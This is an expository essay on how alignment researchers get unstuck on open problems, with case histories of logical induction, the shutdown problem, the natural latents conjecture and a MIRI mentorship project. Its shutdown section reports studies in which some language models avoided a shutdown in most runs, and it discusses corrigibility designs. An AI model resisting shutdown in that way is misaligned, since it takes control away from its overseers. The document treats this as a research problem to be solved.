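# Working on an open alignment problem when there is no clear next step

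## What it means to be stuck on an alignment problem

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. In much of the field, as in the rest of machine learning, researchers train a model, measure how often it misbehaves, change the training and measure again. Other alignment researchers study what a goal is, or how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another, and a competent person can spend months on such questions without knowing what to try next. Researchers who are stuck in this way can try practices such as working small examples by hand or putting the problem away for a while. Which practice is worth trying depends a good deal on what is missing.

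### Problems without a precise statement

A pre-formal problem is one that nobody has yet stated precisely enough for a proof, an algorithm or an experiment to count as settling it. One example is the question of what it would mean for an AI to keep the same goal while its concepts change.

Suppose engineers build an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, so it defines temperature by how atoms move. Then it learns quantum mechanics. Atoms are not fundamental in its new model and may not appear in it at all, so the old goal no longer refers to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model its surroundings.

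De Blanc also tried to solve a small version of the problem. The agent's utility function U assigns each state of the old ontology O₀ a number for how desirable it is. To use U in the new ontology O₁, the agent needs a map φ that turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over states of O₀. It can then score a new state by translating it back and averaging the old utilities, which gives the composite function U∘φ. To find φ, de Blanc searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. He measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In his test case, an agent believes its corridor has four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five cells. The best of ten runs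 mapped the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent still walks to the end.

This is progress, but de Blanc judged the answer correct because it agreed with intuition. (He allowed that, at a stretch, the agent might stop one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected.) We have no comparable intuition about the agent that has just learned quantum mechanics. The problem is therefore still pre-formal even though an algorithm exists, because there is no criterion for when the algorithm's output counts as keeping the same goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would take up the question.

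Work on this kind of difficulty is called deconfusion. It means turning a vague worry, or a set of contradictory intuitions, into questions that people can think about without contradicting themselves. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the theory of alignment since before the field had a name. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update: our new research directions*, described the aim as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that eight plus infinity is infinity will want to subtract infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused. Students today can think about infinity more clearly because they learn concepts that later mathematicians worked hard to develop. The term has since spread, and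 LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, a topic page on the forum where much of this discussion takes place, applies it to any subject.

Soares admitted that the central problem was itself in this state. Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, rather than about a board as chess and Go programs do. But Soares could not explain what that distinction means. He could not say why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits seems to count as a small representation of reality while a chessboard does not. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he suspected that these questions were themselves confused.

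A researcher is stuck when they still want to solve a problem but see no step likely to bring it closer. This can happen even with a well-stated conjecture, while some problems can be worked on before they are formalized. Vivek Hebbar, who worked on a MIRI project in 2022–23, said in a dialogue published as *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) that his own problem was concrete enough to work on although it was nowhere near a formal definition. He added that such a problem depends on having a particular intuition, so one person may understand it well enough to proceed but be unable to convey that understanding to anyone else. Soares tells a similar story about Michael Faraday, who was guided in his work on electromagnetism by an intuition he could convey only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations.

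### Three ways of being stuck

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists the features that people had proposed as marks of a well-structured problem. The main ones are a definite test for any proposed solution, a space of states that contains the starting point and the goal, and a known set of moves between states. All of this must also be usable with a practical amount of computation. Three of Simon's examples each match a condition in which alignment researchers find themselves.

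Sometimes there is no well-posed question. Simon's example is an architect designing an original house, who starts without a definite criterion for a good design or a bounded list of structures or materials. Alignment has many such questions. In *The Plan* (2021), the independent researcher John Wentworth asks, for example, whether a bacterium is an agent, whether it has a utility function, and what it means for one agent to try to help another when their models of the world are entirely different. Some people doubt that the largest question will ever become well posed. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping to solve alignment to hoping that a single paper will solve geopolitical stability.

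In other cases the question is clear but there is no promising approach. In formal logic, the rules define every legal step and a mechanical checker can verify any proof, yet the theorem provers of Simon's day usually failed on hard theorems because the space to search was enormous. Simon observed that what people call ingenuity generally means going outside that space, for instance by using the proof of a different theorem as an analogy. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer, is close to this case because it is stated precisely enough for critics to find flaws in one proposal after another.

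A researcher may also have an approach but no way to check it. The best move in chess is well defined, but a program cannot compute it, so it picks the move with the highest approximate score, which may still lose the game. A chess player can find out by playing on, but someone with a method for aligning a future system may have only an approximate measure of success. Wentworth compares this to an engineer who measures a glider's flight range and improves it year after year without getting any closer to the moon.

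This last condition lacks a feedback loop, the cycle of trying something, seeing whether it worked and adjusting. Raemon, a participant in the MIRI dialogue, asks how any such loop could be made faster, less noisy and richer, meaning that it yields more data per unit of time. A loop can have all of these qualities and still measure the wrong thing, as the glider engineer's does.

The three conditions overlap, and a researcher who gets out of one often ends up in the next. De Blanc began without a question, formulated one, found an algorithm for it, and then had only intuition to check the result against. Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague. He argued that almost no problems are well structured until somebody formalises them for a solver, and he granted that much of the effort goes into formalising them.

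### Why alignment produces all three

Part of the reason is that the systems people worry about most may not exist yet. Researchers usually develop concepts by studying something they can examine, and in 2018 Soares had to reason about smarter-than-human AI largely from game-playing programs and an analogy with evolution. This is less of an excuse now. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), holds that present systems already contain enough that nobody understands to occupy researchers for decades. Studying these systems helps researchers find questions and lines of attack, but it helps less with checking answers, since a result about present models may not carry over to later ones.

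Feedback is weakest on whether results carry over from tests to the real case. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, calls the core difficulty "generalisation without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI to reject catastrophically dangerous options when it really has them, but nobody can safely give it such an option to see what it does. Every available test therefore differs from the real case in the way that matters, because the AI doesn't really have the dangerous option.

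The third source of trouble is the choice of problem. Thomas Kwa, looking back on the MIRI project, concluded that a line of attack has to be both tractable and relevant to be useful. His team dropped several directions because they turned out to be intractable or irrelevant, and he felt that it learned very little from dropping them. If one direction in five were tractable and, independently, one in five were relevant, only one in twenty-five would be worth pursuing. In practice the two may well be negatively correlated, because the simplification that makes a problem tractable often removes the hard part.

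People also disagree about which directions are relevant. MIRI researchers studied how an agent could build successors it had reason to trust. They framed this as a problem about proof systems proving things about other proof systems, which gave them definite mathematics to do. Wentworth objected in *The Plan* that someone trying to understand agents in general, including bacteria, would never have chosen that framing. No theorem could settle the disagreement, because it was about what the theorems were for.

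Laboratories with plenty of models to experiment on also get stuck. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes a central challenge as finding concrete technical work that people can do today to address the risks of a future world radically transformed by AI.

Researchers in ordinary machine learning can more easily leave a problem when they are stuck. After talking to dozens of people at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kwa had the impression that a typical author who met an opaque and intractable problem would drop it for something else that would yield a paper. He admitted to having little machine-learning experience himself, but his impression is plausible, since a researcher who aims to contribute to a large field can contribute elsewhere in it. Alignment researchers have less freedom to switch because their new work must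 still serve the end goal. Kwa still thought it reasonable to give up on one angle and try another. Raemon worried that people who find the theory hopeless move to work where they can make progress but which mostly makes AI systems more capable. Wentworth came to think that something similar had happened to the field as a whole, and in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he likened most of its members to people searching for their keys under the streetlight.

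### Whether the difficulty is special to alignment

Wentworth's argument that alignment is especially difficult starts from what he calls fundamental confusion. Researchers do not know which questions matter most, which approximations hold, what they can safely ignore or how to break the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but have no reason to expect those answers to hold for new kinds of systems. People who put satellites into orbit know all of these things, and know that their way of dividing up the job will work for the next launch.

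In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of alignment research. Much of it looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Another part is conceptual, and there people have to rely on "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy and futurism, where the record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker. Scientists in other fields do conceptual work too, but Carlsmith says in the discussion under the essay that their concepts keep getting rich empirical feedback.

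*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on LessWrong, argues the opposite. Judging the value of research is hard in every field, and often the only reliable method is to wait and see what comes of it. Neuroscience has a reputation for being rich in data and poor in theory. In machine learning, a researcher can show that a metric improved but have chosen the wrong metric. According to the essay, only the last step is unusually hard to verify in alignment, which is judging whether the assumptions behind a piece of work are valid and whether the work will make advanced AI safer. Judging technical correctness, or how much further research a paper will prompt, is no harder than in other fields.

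Older ideas about science support this side. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, uses Thomas Kuhn's term for a science whose members have not yet agreed on concepts, theories and methods. Other sciences have been through that stage. Simon saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems need a new kind of problem-solving process.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different decisions. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* is about whether companies could train AI systems to do safety research, and for that purpose it may be enough that people can judge a paper by ordinary standards. Someone deciding what to work on needs the last step, because relevance depends on it. So the special difficulty probably lies much more in choosing and abandoning problems than in the daily work on a chosen problem. The record since 2021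 does not settle the matter. In 2021, Wentworth expected the field to acquire a workable paradigm within about five years, and by December 2024 he called that hope "basically dead". But he attributed the failure to researchers' preference for easy problems, which is also a problem in young sciences.

### What the evidence can support

If the daily work is ordinary, evidence from other fields about getting unstuck should apply to it. There is little other evidence. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of research practices on alignment problems, and it is hard to see how anyone would score such a trial.

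Most of the evidence from inside the field is first-person testimony. It is good evidence of what people did and how it felt, but weaker evidence of what helped. The members of the MIRI project agreed that it had achieved little towards solving alignment, but disagreed about why. Kwa blamed a shortage of concrete problems. His teammate Jeremy Gillen found that complaint odd, since turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. He counted his months on the project among the most instructive of his life. Testimony about success has a similar weakness. Soares added "according to me, at least" to his claim that MIRI had a history of success at deconfusion.

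Writers who use cases from the history of science choose them already knowing how they turned out. Soares chose Faraday, whose intuitions turned out to be mostly right. Nobody keeps a list of the people whose equally strong intuitions produced nothing. Kwa drew the opposite lesson from biology, where John von Neumann reasoned that heredity must be digital, but it took crystallography data to reveal the structure of DNA. Kwa later added a note directing readers to a comment with important context. A historical case can show that a practice has worked at least once, which is useful to know when the practice looks absurd, but it doesn't show how often the practice works.

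Controlled evidence comes mainly from psychology. Experimenters can randomly assign people to take a break or keep working, so they can test whether the break caused a difference, which a memoir can't establish. But the tasks usually last minutes, and most are either puzzles whose answer the experimenter already knows or exercises in listing ideas that judges can score the same day. The puzzles are well structured by Simon's standard, since there is a test for a solution and the participant lacks only a way to find one. Such experiments may be useful to a researcher who has a clear question but doesn't know how to approach it, but they are of very little use to one who has no question yet, or who has an answer and no way to check it.

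## Alignment problems that stayed stuck, and what moved them

Some alignment problems stay stuck for years, while psychology experiments last minutes, so we have to look at a problem's history to see what finally moved it. We can do that only if somebody wrote down the failed attempts as well as the successful one. Fairly full records exist for logical uncertainty, the shutdown problem, the natural latents conjecture, and a team that worked at MIRI for a year and solved very little.

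### Logical uncertainty, 2013 to 2016

Probability theory explains how to respond to a new observation, but not how to handle uncertainty about what follows from facts you already have. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), so a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any computation. No real reasoner can do this, so a theory of how an AI should reason with limited computing power needs some other rule.

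The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950. It lasted so long partly because nobody knew what would count as a solution, so people listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have, and some of these turned out to conflict. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues described an attractive way to assign probabilities to sentences, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no algorithm could even approximate it.

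Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* says that in 2013 he was looking for a good prior, meaning a starting assignment of probabilities to all the sentences of a theory. He took sets of sentences whose probabilities should sum to one and repeatedly shifted the probabilities towards that total. In December he described this to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meet-up. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the question. They worked on the proposal together and gave it up in 2014, when they saw that it could respond very badly to an observation.

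That August, a conversation at MIRI about the distant digits of π led Garrabrant to a narrower target, which he called the Benford test. Benford's law says that in many sequences about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1. In the test, an algorithm must give the probability that a number begins with a 1 when the number is far too large to compute in the time available. If the first digits in the sequence look random to every fast method, the algorithm's answer should converge to the true frequency of leading 1s. Garrabrant's group failed to pass the test for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, but he thought it "really hacky and ugly".

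He then noticed that this algorithm might never settle on a stable probability for even one sentence. Demski's prior did converge, to beliefs that were logically consistent in the limit. Garrabrant now had a separate algorithm for each goal, and he looked for one that met both, hoping this would force him to find something less hacky. Over the following months he defined an intermediate goal, found a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, made the test harder and passed the harder version.

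In February 2016, while walking to work, Garrabrant saw that his two goals, passing the Benford test and having beliefs that are consistent in the limit, were special cases of one property. Suppose a gambler starts with finite wealth, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day and bets whenever they like. If the reasoner fails the Benford test, one type of gambler can win without limit. If its beliefs are inconsistent in the limit, another type can. A reasoner that no such gambler can beat therefore meets both goals. Garrabrant and his colleague Jessica Taylor worked out the core of the proof the same day and spent the next six months tidying the theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the conference paper on the earlier approach, came out that July, when Garrabrant already had a better approach.

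The finished criterion treats probabilities as prices. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ), between $0 and $1, for a share that pays $1 if the sentence φ is true. By that day a theorem prover has produced a finite set Dₙ of proved sentences. A trader is an algorithm that chooses how many shares Tᵢ(φ) to buy on each day i, with negative numbers for sales. Let W be a possible world, which makes each sentence true (1) or false (0). After n days the trader's profit in W is

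Vₙ(W) = Σᵢ≤ₙ Σ_φ Tᵢ(φ) · [W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)].

The trader exploits the market if the set of values {Vₙ(W) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ} is bounded below but not above, meaning that its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The sequence of prices P₁, P₂, … satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently" means in time polynomial in n, although *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this choice is not crucial.

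To see why the criterion leads to sensible beliefs, suppose the reasoner always prices shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, and each share pays a dollar if the statement is true. A trader who sells these shares pays out on about one in ten, so it makes about ten cents a share. If it never sells more than it can afford to cover, its risk stays finite while its profit grows without limit. The reasoner can only prevent this by letting the price fall towards ten cents.

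A computable reasoner can meet the criterion because, for any trader, there are prices at which the trader would not trade, and an algorithm can combine more and more traders into one "supertrader" and set prices against it. This requires traders' strategies to vary continuously with the prices, because a trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would trade at any price. According to an abridged version of *Logical Induction*, the continuity condition also lets the market avoid the classic paradoxes of self-reference.

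Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people had wanted from a solution. They designed the algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. This is good evidence that they had found a natural concept rather than just tuning an algorithm to pass their own tests. However, they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is far too slow to use and gives no guidance on which questions deserve thought.

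The idea of judging beliefs by whether a bookmaker could exploit them is decades old. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used it to justify ordinary probability theory, and in 1967 Ian Hacking looked for a weaker version for limited reasoners. By February 2016, Garrabrant also had two exact tests and a separate algorithm that passed each, and he had spent about ten months trying to pass both with one algorithm.

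### The shutdown problem, 2015 to 2026

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that lets people turn it off but is otherwise good at its job. Nate Soares and colleagues posed it in 2015 as part of the broader problem of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues tried to write a utility function for the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button, but left the problem open.

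In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved results that help to explain why the shutdown problem was hard. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or act to make someone more or less likely to press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably act to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

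So a safe agent must have no preference between outcomes where the shutdown button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't. This requirement makes an agent useless if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose such an agent collects coins. It must be indifferent between shutting down with one coin and carrying on to collect ten, or eleven. By transitivity it is then indifferent between collecting ten coins and collecting eleven, so it has no reason to do its job.

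Thornley proposed giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent, and still lack one after a coin is added to one of them. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has a preference between two trajectories only if they are equally long. It can prefer eleven coins to ten in a long trajectory, and two to one in a short trajectory, without preferring either length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but starts from a game in which the machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown.

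Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by training agents in small grid worlds where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. As Thorstad reports, the experimenters scored each policy π on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the length L of the agent's life,

Neutrality(π) = −Σₗ Pr(L = l | π) · log₂ Pr(L = l | π),

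which is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins C that the agent collects in a life of length l with the number that the best policy π*ₗ for that length would collect, and averages over lengths:

Usefulness(π) = Σₗ Pr(L = l | π) · E_π(C | L = l) / E_π*ₗ(C | L = l).

If a life can last either two steps or five, an agent that always presses the delay button scores zero on Neutrality, and one that presses it half the time scores one bit. Both can have perfect Usefulness. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

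Thorstad's main objection is that this neutrality sacrifices too much. A neutral agent chooses the longer life only half the time, however many coins it offers, so there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. This is a fair description, and Cullen and colleagues know that what they call Usefulness differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. But an agent that extended its life whenever the reward was large enough would be resisting shutdown for exactly the reason people worry about. It is still unclear whether designers can get neutrality where they want it without also making agents careless about finishing long tasks.

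Thorstad also doubts that the theorem describes the case that matters. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent that is asked to shut down may likewise learn from the request that carrying on would be harmful, or may care about respecting the request. Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that such training is only necessary if the agent would otherwise ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and nobody has shown that it would.

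Experiments on language models have not yet settled this. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solving mathematics problems learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models complied every time when the instructions also explained how to shut down. Much of the resistance may well have come from confusion about the task. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on which Thornley also worked, may help here because it inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks and analyses the reasons agents give for carrying on.

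Thornley's proposal required no new data, so in principle somebody could have made it in 2015. He asked which assumptions about preferences caused the problem, proved that they did, and dropped one. The grid-world experiments followed because POST is precise enough to train an agent towards and measure the result. People still disagree about whether POST is the right thing to measure, so the problem remains unsolved despite much progress.

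### The natural latents conjecture, 2025 to 2026

John Wentworth and David Lorell were stuck on an exact conjecture about natural latents that they couldn't prove. Natural latents are their candidate for the concepts that agents with different ontologies would share. A latent is an unobserved variable Λ that helps explain observed ones, and the conjecture concerns the case of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂.

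A stochastic natural latent, to within an error ε, satisfies three conditions:

- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε
- I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε
- I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε

Here I(A; B | C) is the information that A gives about B when C is already known. So Λ accounts for nearly everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and once either is known, the other gives almost no further information about Λ. A deterministic natural latent keeps the first condition and replaces the other two with H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H measures remaining uncertainty. This is stronger because each variable alone must determine Λ almost exactly.

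Suppose a die has an unknown bias, X₁ is 500 rolls of it, and X₂ is another 500. The bias is approximately a stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because 500 rolls don't reveal it to ten decimal places. Rounding the bias would help, but if the rounding is too coarse, the two sets of rolls share information that the rounded value doesn't explain. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a good compromise always exists, meaning that whenever there is a stochastic natural latent with error ε, there should be a deterministic one with roughly the same error, such as 2ε or 3ε. If so, they could use the deterministic kind, which is much cleaner mathematically, without losing generality.

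On 21 April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof. Four months later they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which bounds the error at nine times the original. They had been "bottlenecked pretty hard" on the problem and expected nearly all their later work to build on the result.

Jeremy Gillen, who had been on the MIRI team with Kwa, and Alfred Harwood had been about to try for the bounty themselves. They decided to work through the published proof instead, partly for practice and partly to improve the bound. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The proof replaced the original latent with a new one, redrawn at random using only one of the observed variables, and relied on a claim that this could increase the error only by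 a small multiple. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood built counterexamples in which the increase had no limit. For a while, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

Gillen and Harwood then worked part-time on proving the conjecture themselves. By January 2026 they had almost proved it for the special case where both variables have two equally likely values. In that case, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. Tens of hours of computer search over other small cases found no higher ratio. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but had no good leads on a general proof. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

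Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof. He had spent about a month trying different ways to use frontier language models to state and prove the theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Under the theorem, any distribution over two finite variables has a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the total for any stochastic latent. Lorell thought this was a stronger form of the statement he had been aiming for, though with an absurdly large constant, and he said he had not gone through the proof's internals very carefully.

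The remaining risk was that the models had proved something slightly different from the conjecture. One reader had already written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand, and derived that version from Lorell's files. Others, some also using AI models, brought the constant below 7 with a proof that Lean also accepts. A separate computer calculation indicates that the constant can't be as low as 2 in general.

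Before August the conjecture already had an exact statement, good numerical support and a mechanical way to check any proof. The change was that language models had become good enough to search for a proof, at least when Lorell used them. Another reader had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable to do the same. He got a similar claimed result, but the model kept finding and repairing flaws in it, and he gave up.

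So far, the proof has helped less with understanding. The invalid argument of 2025 had seemed to explain why deterministic latents exist, and the people who wrote it had been pleased with the insight. Nobody wants to read the valid one. Lorell is now looking for a simpler proof, ideally one that shows how to construct the latent.

### The MIRI team, 2022 to 2023

The team Soares mentored had no exact problem statement to work on. In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa says the team began in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and himself. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January, and Gillen in May. Soares talked with them for about four hours a day, but only one week in six. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and none of the others had spent more than a year and a half on research.

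They set out to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's claim that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalise much further than its alignment does. At first they asked how various alignment proposals would fail when this happened. Over the year their aim shifted to understanding idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. They repeatedly took up an angle and dropped it after a few days or months.

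Secrecy made this harder. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because he thought they might help others build more capable AI, and the team needed his approval to pass on what he did share. Because the project was meant to help the team absorb his way of thinking, they found it hard to tell which later ideas they were free to share, and they shared very little. Kwa came to think this was a mistake. When they finally discussed the work with another researcher, Buck, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

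The team considered writing an explanation of the sharp left turn but never did. By Kwa's account, it had produced no impressive research a year after starting. It did patch some flaws in small models of agents. Kwa spent months on a couple of side projects that he thought Soares approved of, then learned that Soares wasn't excited about them.

The members disagree about what to conclude. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" and went down to quarter time in March 2023. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication between them. But he didn't think they would have done better alone, since they had bet on learning how Soares worked. Gillen guessed communication problems had roughly halved the project's speed. He still thought Soares had done a good job given his goals, and he valued the help with research methods in the last few months.

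Barnett was somewhere between them. He was disappointed by the lack of progress and thought the team had lost several months on work Soares didn't consider promising, but he also felt much less confused about alignment than he had a year earlier. Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had started near the end of June, and said he would not have found it without Soares.

Soares remembered the arrangement differently. He said he had been reluctant to invest much personal attention and had offered money instead, and that the occasional weeks of mentoring were a compromise that both sides were sad about. He added that his hopes weren't what had been driving the project. His account helps explain the odd schedule, but the schedule still wasn't a good one for beginners working on a pre-formal problem.

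If there was any progress, it came around June 2023. Barnett recalls that the team then began to understand what Soares wanted and to practise specific research methods, though he thought it "too little, too late". Hebbar's new direction dates from the same month. Some of the benefit may also have come later. Gillen left intending to practise on similar but easier problems, and two years later he was checking the natural latents proof. Nobody can say how much his months on the team contributed to finding the flaw, but an assessment in September 2023 would have been too early to include it.

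### The cases nobody writes up

Logical counterfactuals are one problem that has seen little progress despite years of work. The problem is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet mathematicians can sensibly say, for instance, that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. The question matters for decision theory because an agent that runs a fixed program may need to consider what would happen if the program made a different choice from the one it will in fact make. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm's performance on this problem "interesting but unclear", and there is still no generally accepted answer.

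Few people write histories of such problems. Garrabrant wrote his because people kept asking how he had found logical induction, which they wouldn't have asked if he had failed. Failed attempts are sometimes published, but they have to be unusual. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (June 2015), Garrabrant described an approach to the Benford test that didn't work, and explained that he was including it only because its failure was "surprising and insightful". The MIRI dialogue is valuable partly because teams so rarely discuss a disappointing year in public.

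Any list of practices drawn from success stories is distorted, because it leaves out the people who did the same things and stayed stuck. Suppose a hundred researchers are stuck, all of them go for walks, and three solve their problems. Every success story will include a walk, even if walking made no difference. To tell whether walking helps, we would need the success rates of researchers who walk and of those who don't, and nobody has either figure for alignment research.

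Knowing the outcome also changes how the earlier work looks. If Garrabrant's history stopped in January 2016, it would show one abandoned prior, one hacky algorithm, and a goal that kept changing, which isn't so different from the MIRI team's year. After February 2016, the same events look like steps towards a theorem. But an observer could have seen at the time that Garrabrant's attempts left him with tests the next attempt had to pass, while Kwa felt that his team learned very little from the directions it dropped. That difference might help identify which stuck projects are worth continuing, but this is a guess from only two cases.

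A better check would be to take lists of open problems written before anyone knew which would be solved, and find out what happened to each problem. *Logical Induction* (2016) ends with one such list, which includes reasoning about counterfactuals.

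## Generating and ranking questions

Garrabrant and colleagues could end *Logical Induction* with a list of open problems because they had just finished a theory and could see what it left out. Someone with only a vague worry about AI has to find questions before ranking them. Most advice on finding questions comes from people's accounts of their own experience, with some support from psychology experiments. Ranking them is partly a matter of arithmetic.

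### Two intuitions in tension

In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, Thomas Kwa describes the method Soares used with the MIRI team. The researcher looks for something that seems both possible and impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Examining the two intuitions usually changes them, so the researcher may repeat the process several times before there is a theory to build or a hypothesis to test.

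Kwa illustrates this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program is meant to infer what someone wants from how they act. Lawrence Chan had told him that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley worked on a tension of this kind. Theorems show that behaviour does not determine preferences, yet people get a good idea of what others want by watching them.

To see why such theorems hold, let R be what a person wants and P be their planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour π = P(R). Suppose a woman at a buffet walks past the cake and takes a salad. She may prefer salad and choose well, or prefer cake and choose as badly as possible. Any R fits what she did if P ignores R and outputs π. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd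 combinations of planner and preferences are about as simple as the sensible one.

Still, nobody at the buffet concludes that she loves cake. The theorem is correct, so the other guests must be relying on something besides her behaviour, presumably assumptions about how people choose. That suggests narrower questions. What do people assume about each other's planning? How many of those assumptions would designers have to give a program, and could the program learn the rest?

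According to Kwa, CHAI left the confused stage fairly quickly and went on to computer science theory and experiments, which his own team never did. He guessed that CHAI's problem was simpler. He also said that inverse reinforcement learning "didn't go anywhere", though he still thought the example supported the method. This is a second-hand account of one case, so it shows only that two conflicting intuitions can lead to questions people can work on.

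Kwa thought decision theory might have developed the same way, though he wasn't sure. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one. But people who reason like this predictably end up poorer, which seems odd for a rational policy. Kwa suggested that people became less confused when they decided that getting good outcomes mattered more than following principles that sounded rational.

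Kwa complained that he never learned how to find such a pair of intuitions. He felt competent at examining intuitions once he had them, but how anyone came up with them was "pretty mysterious" to him, and the ones his teammates tried to share seemed either dumb or inscrutable. In one exercise about free will, Asher drives past a cliff and feels that he could have swerved off it, but in a deterministic universe he couldn't have. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He thought that a researcher without an exciting confusion to resolve has no line of attack, and he knew of no reliable way to find such a confusion.

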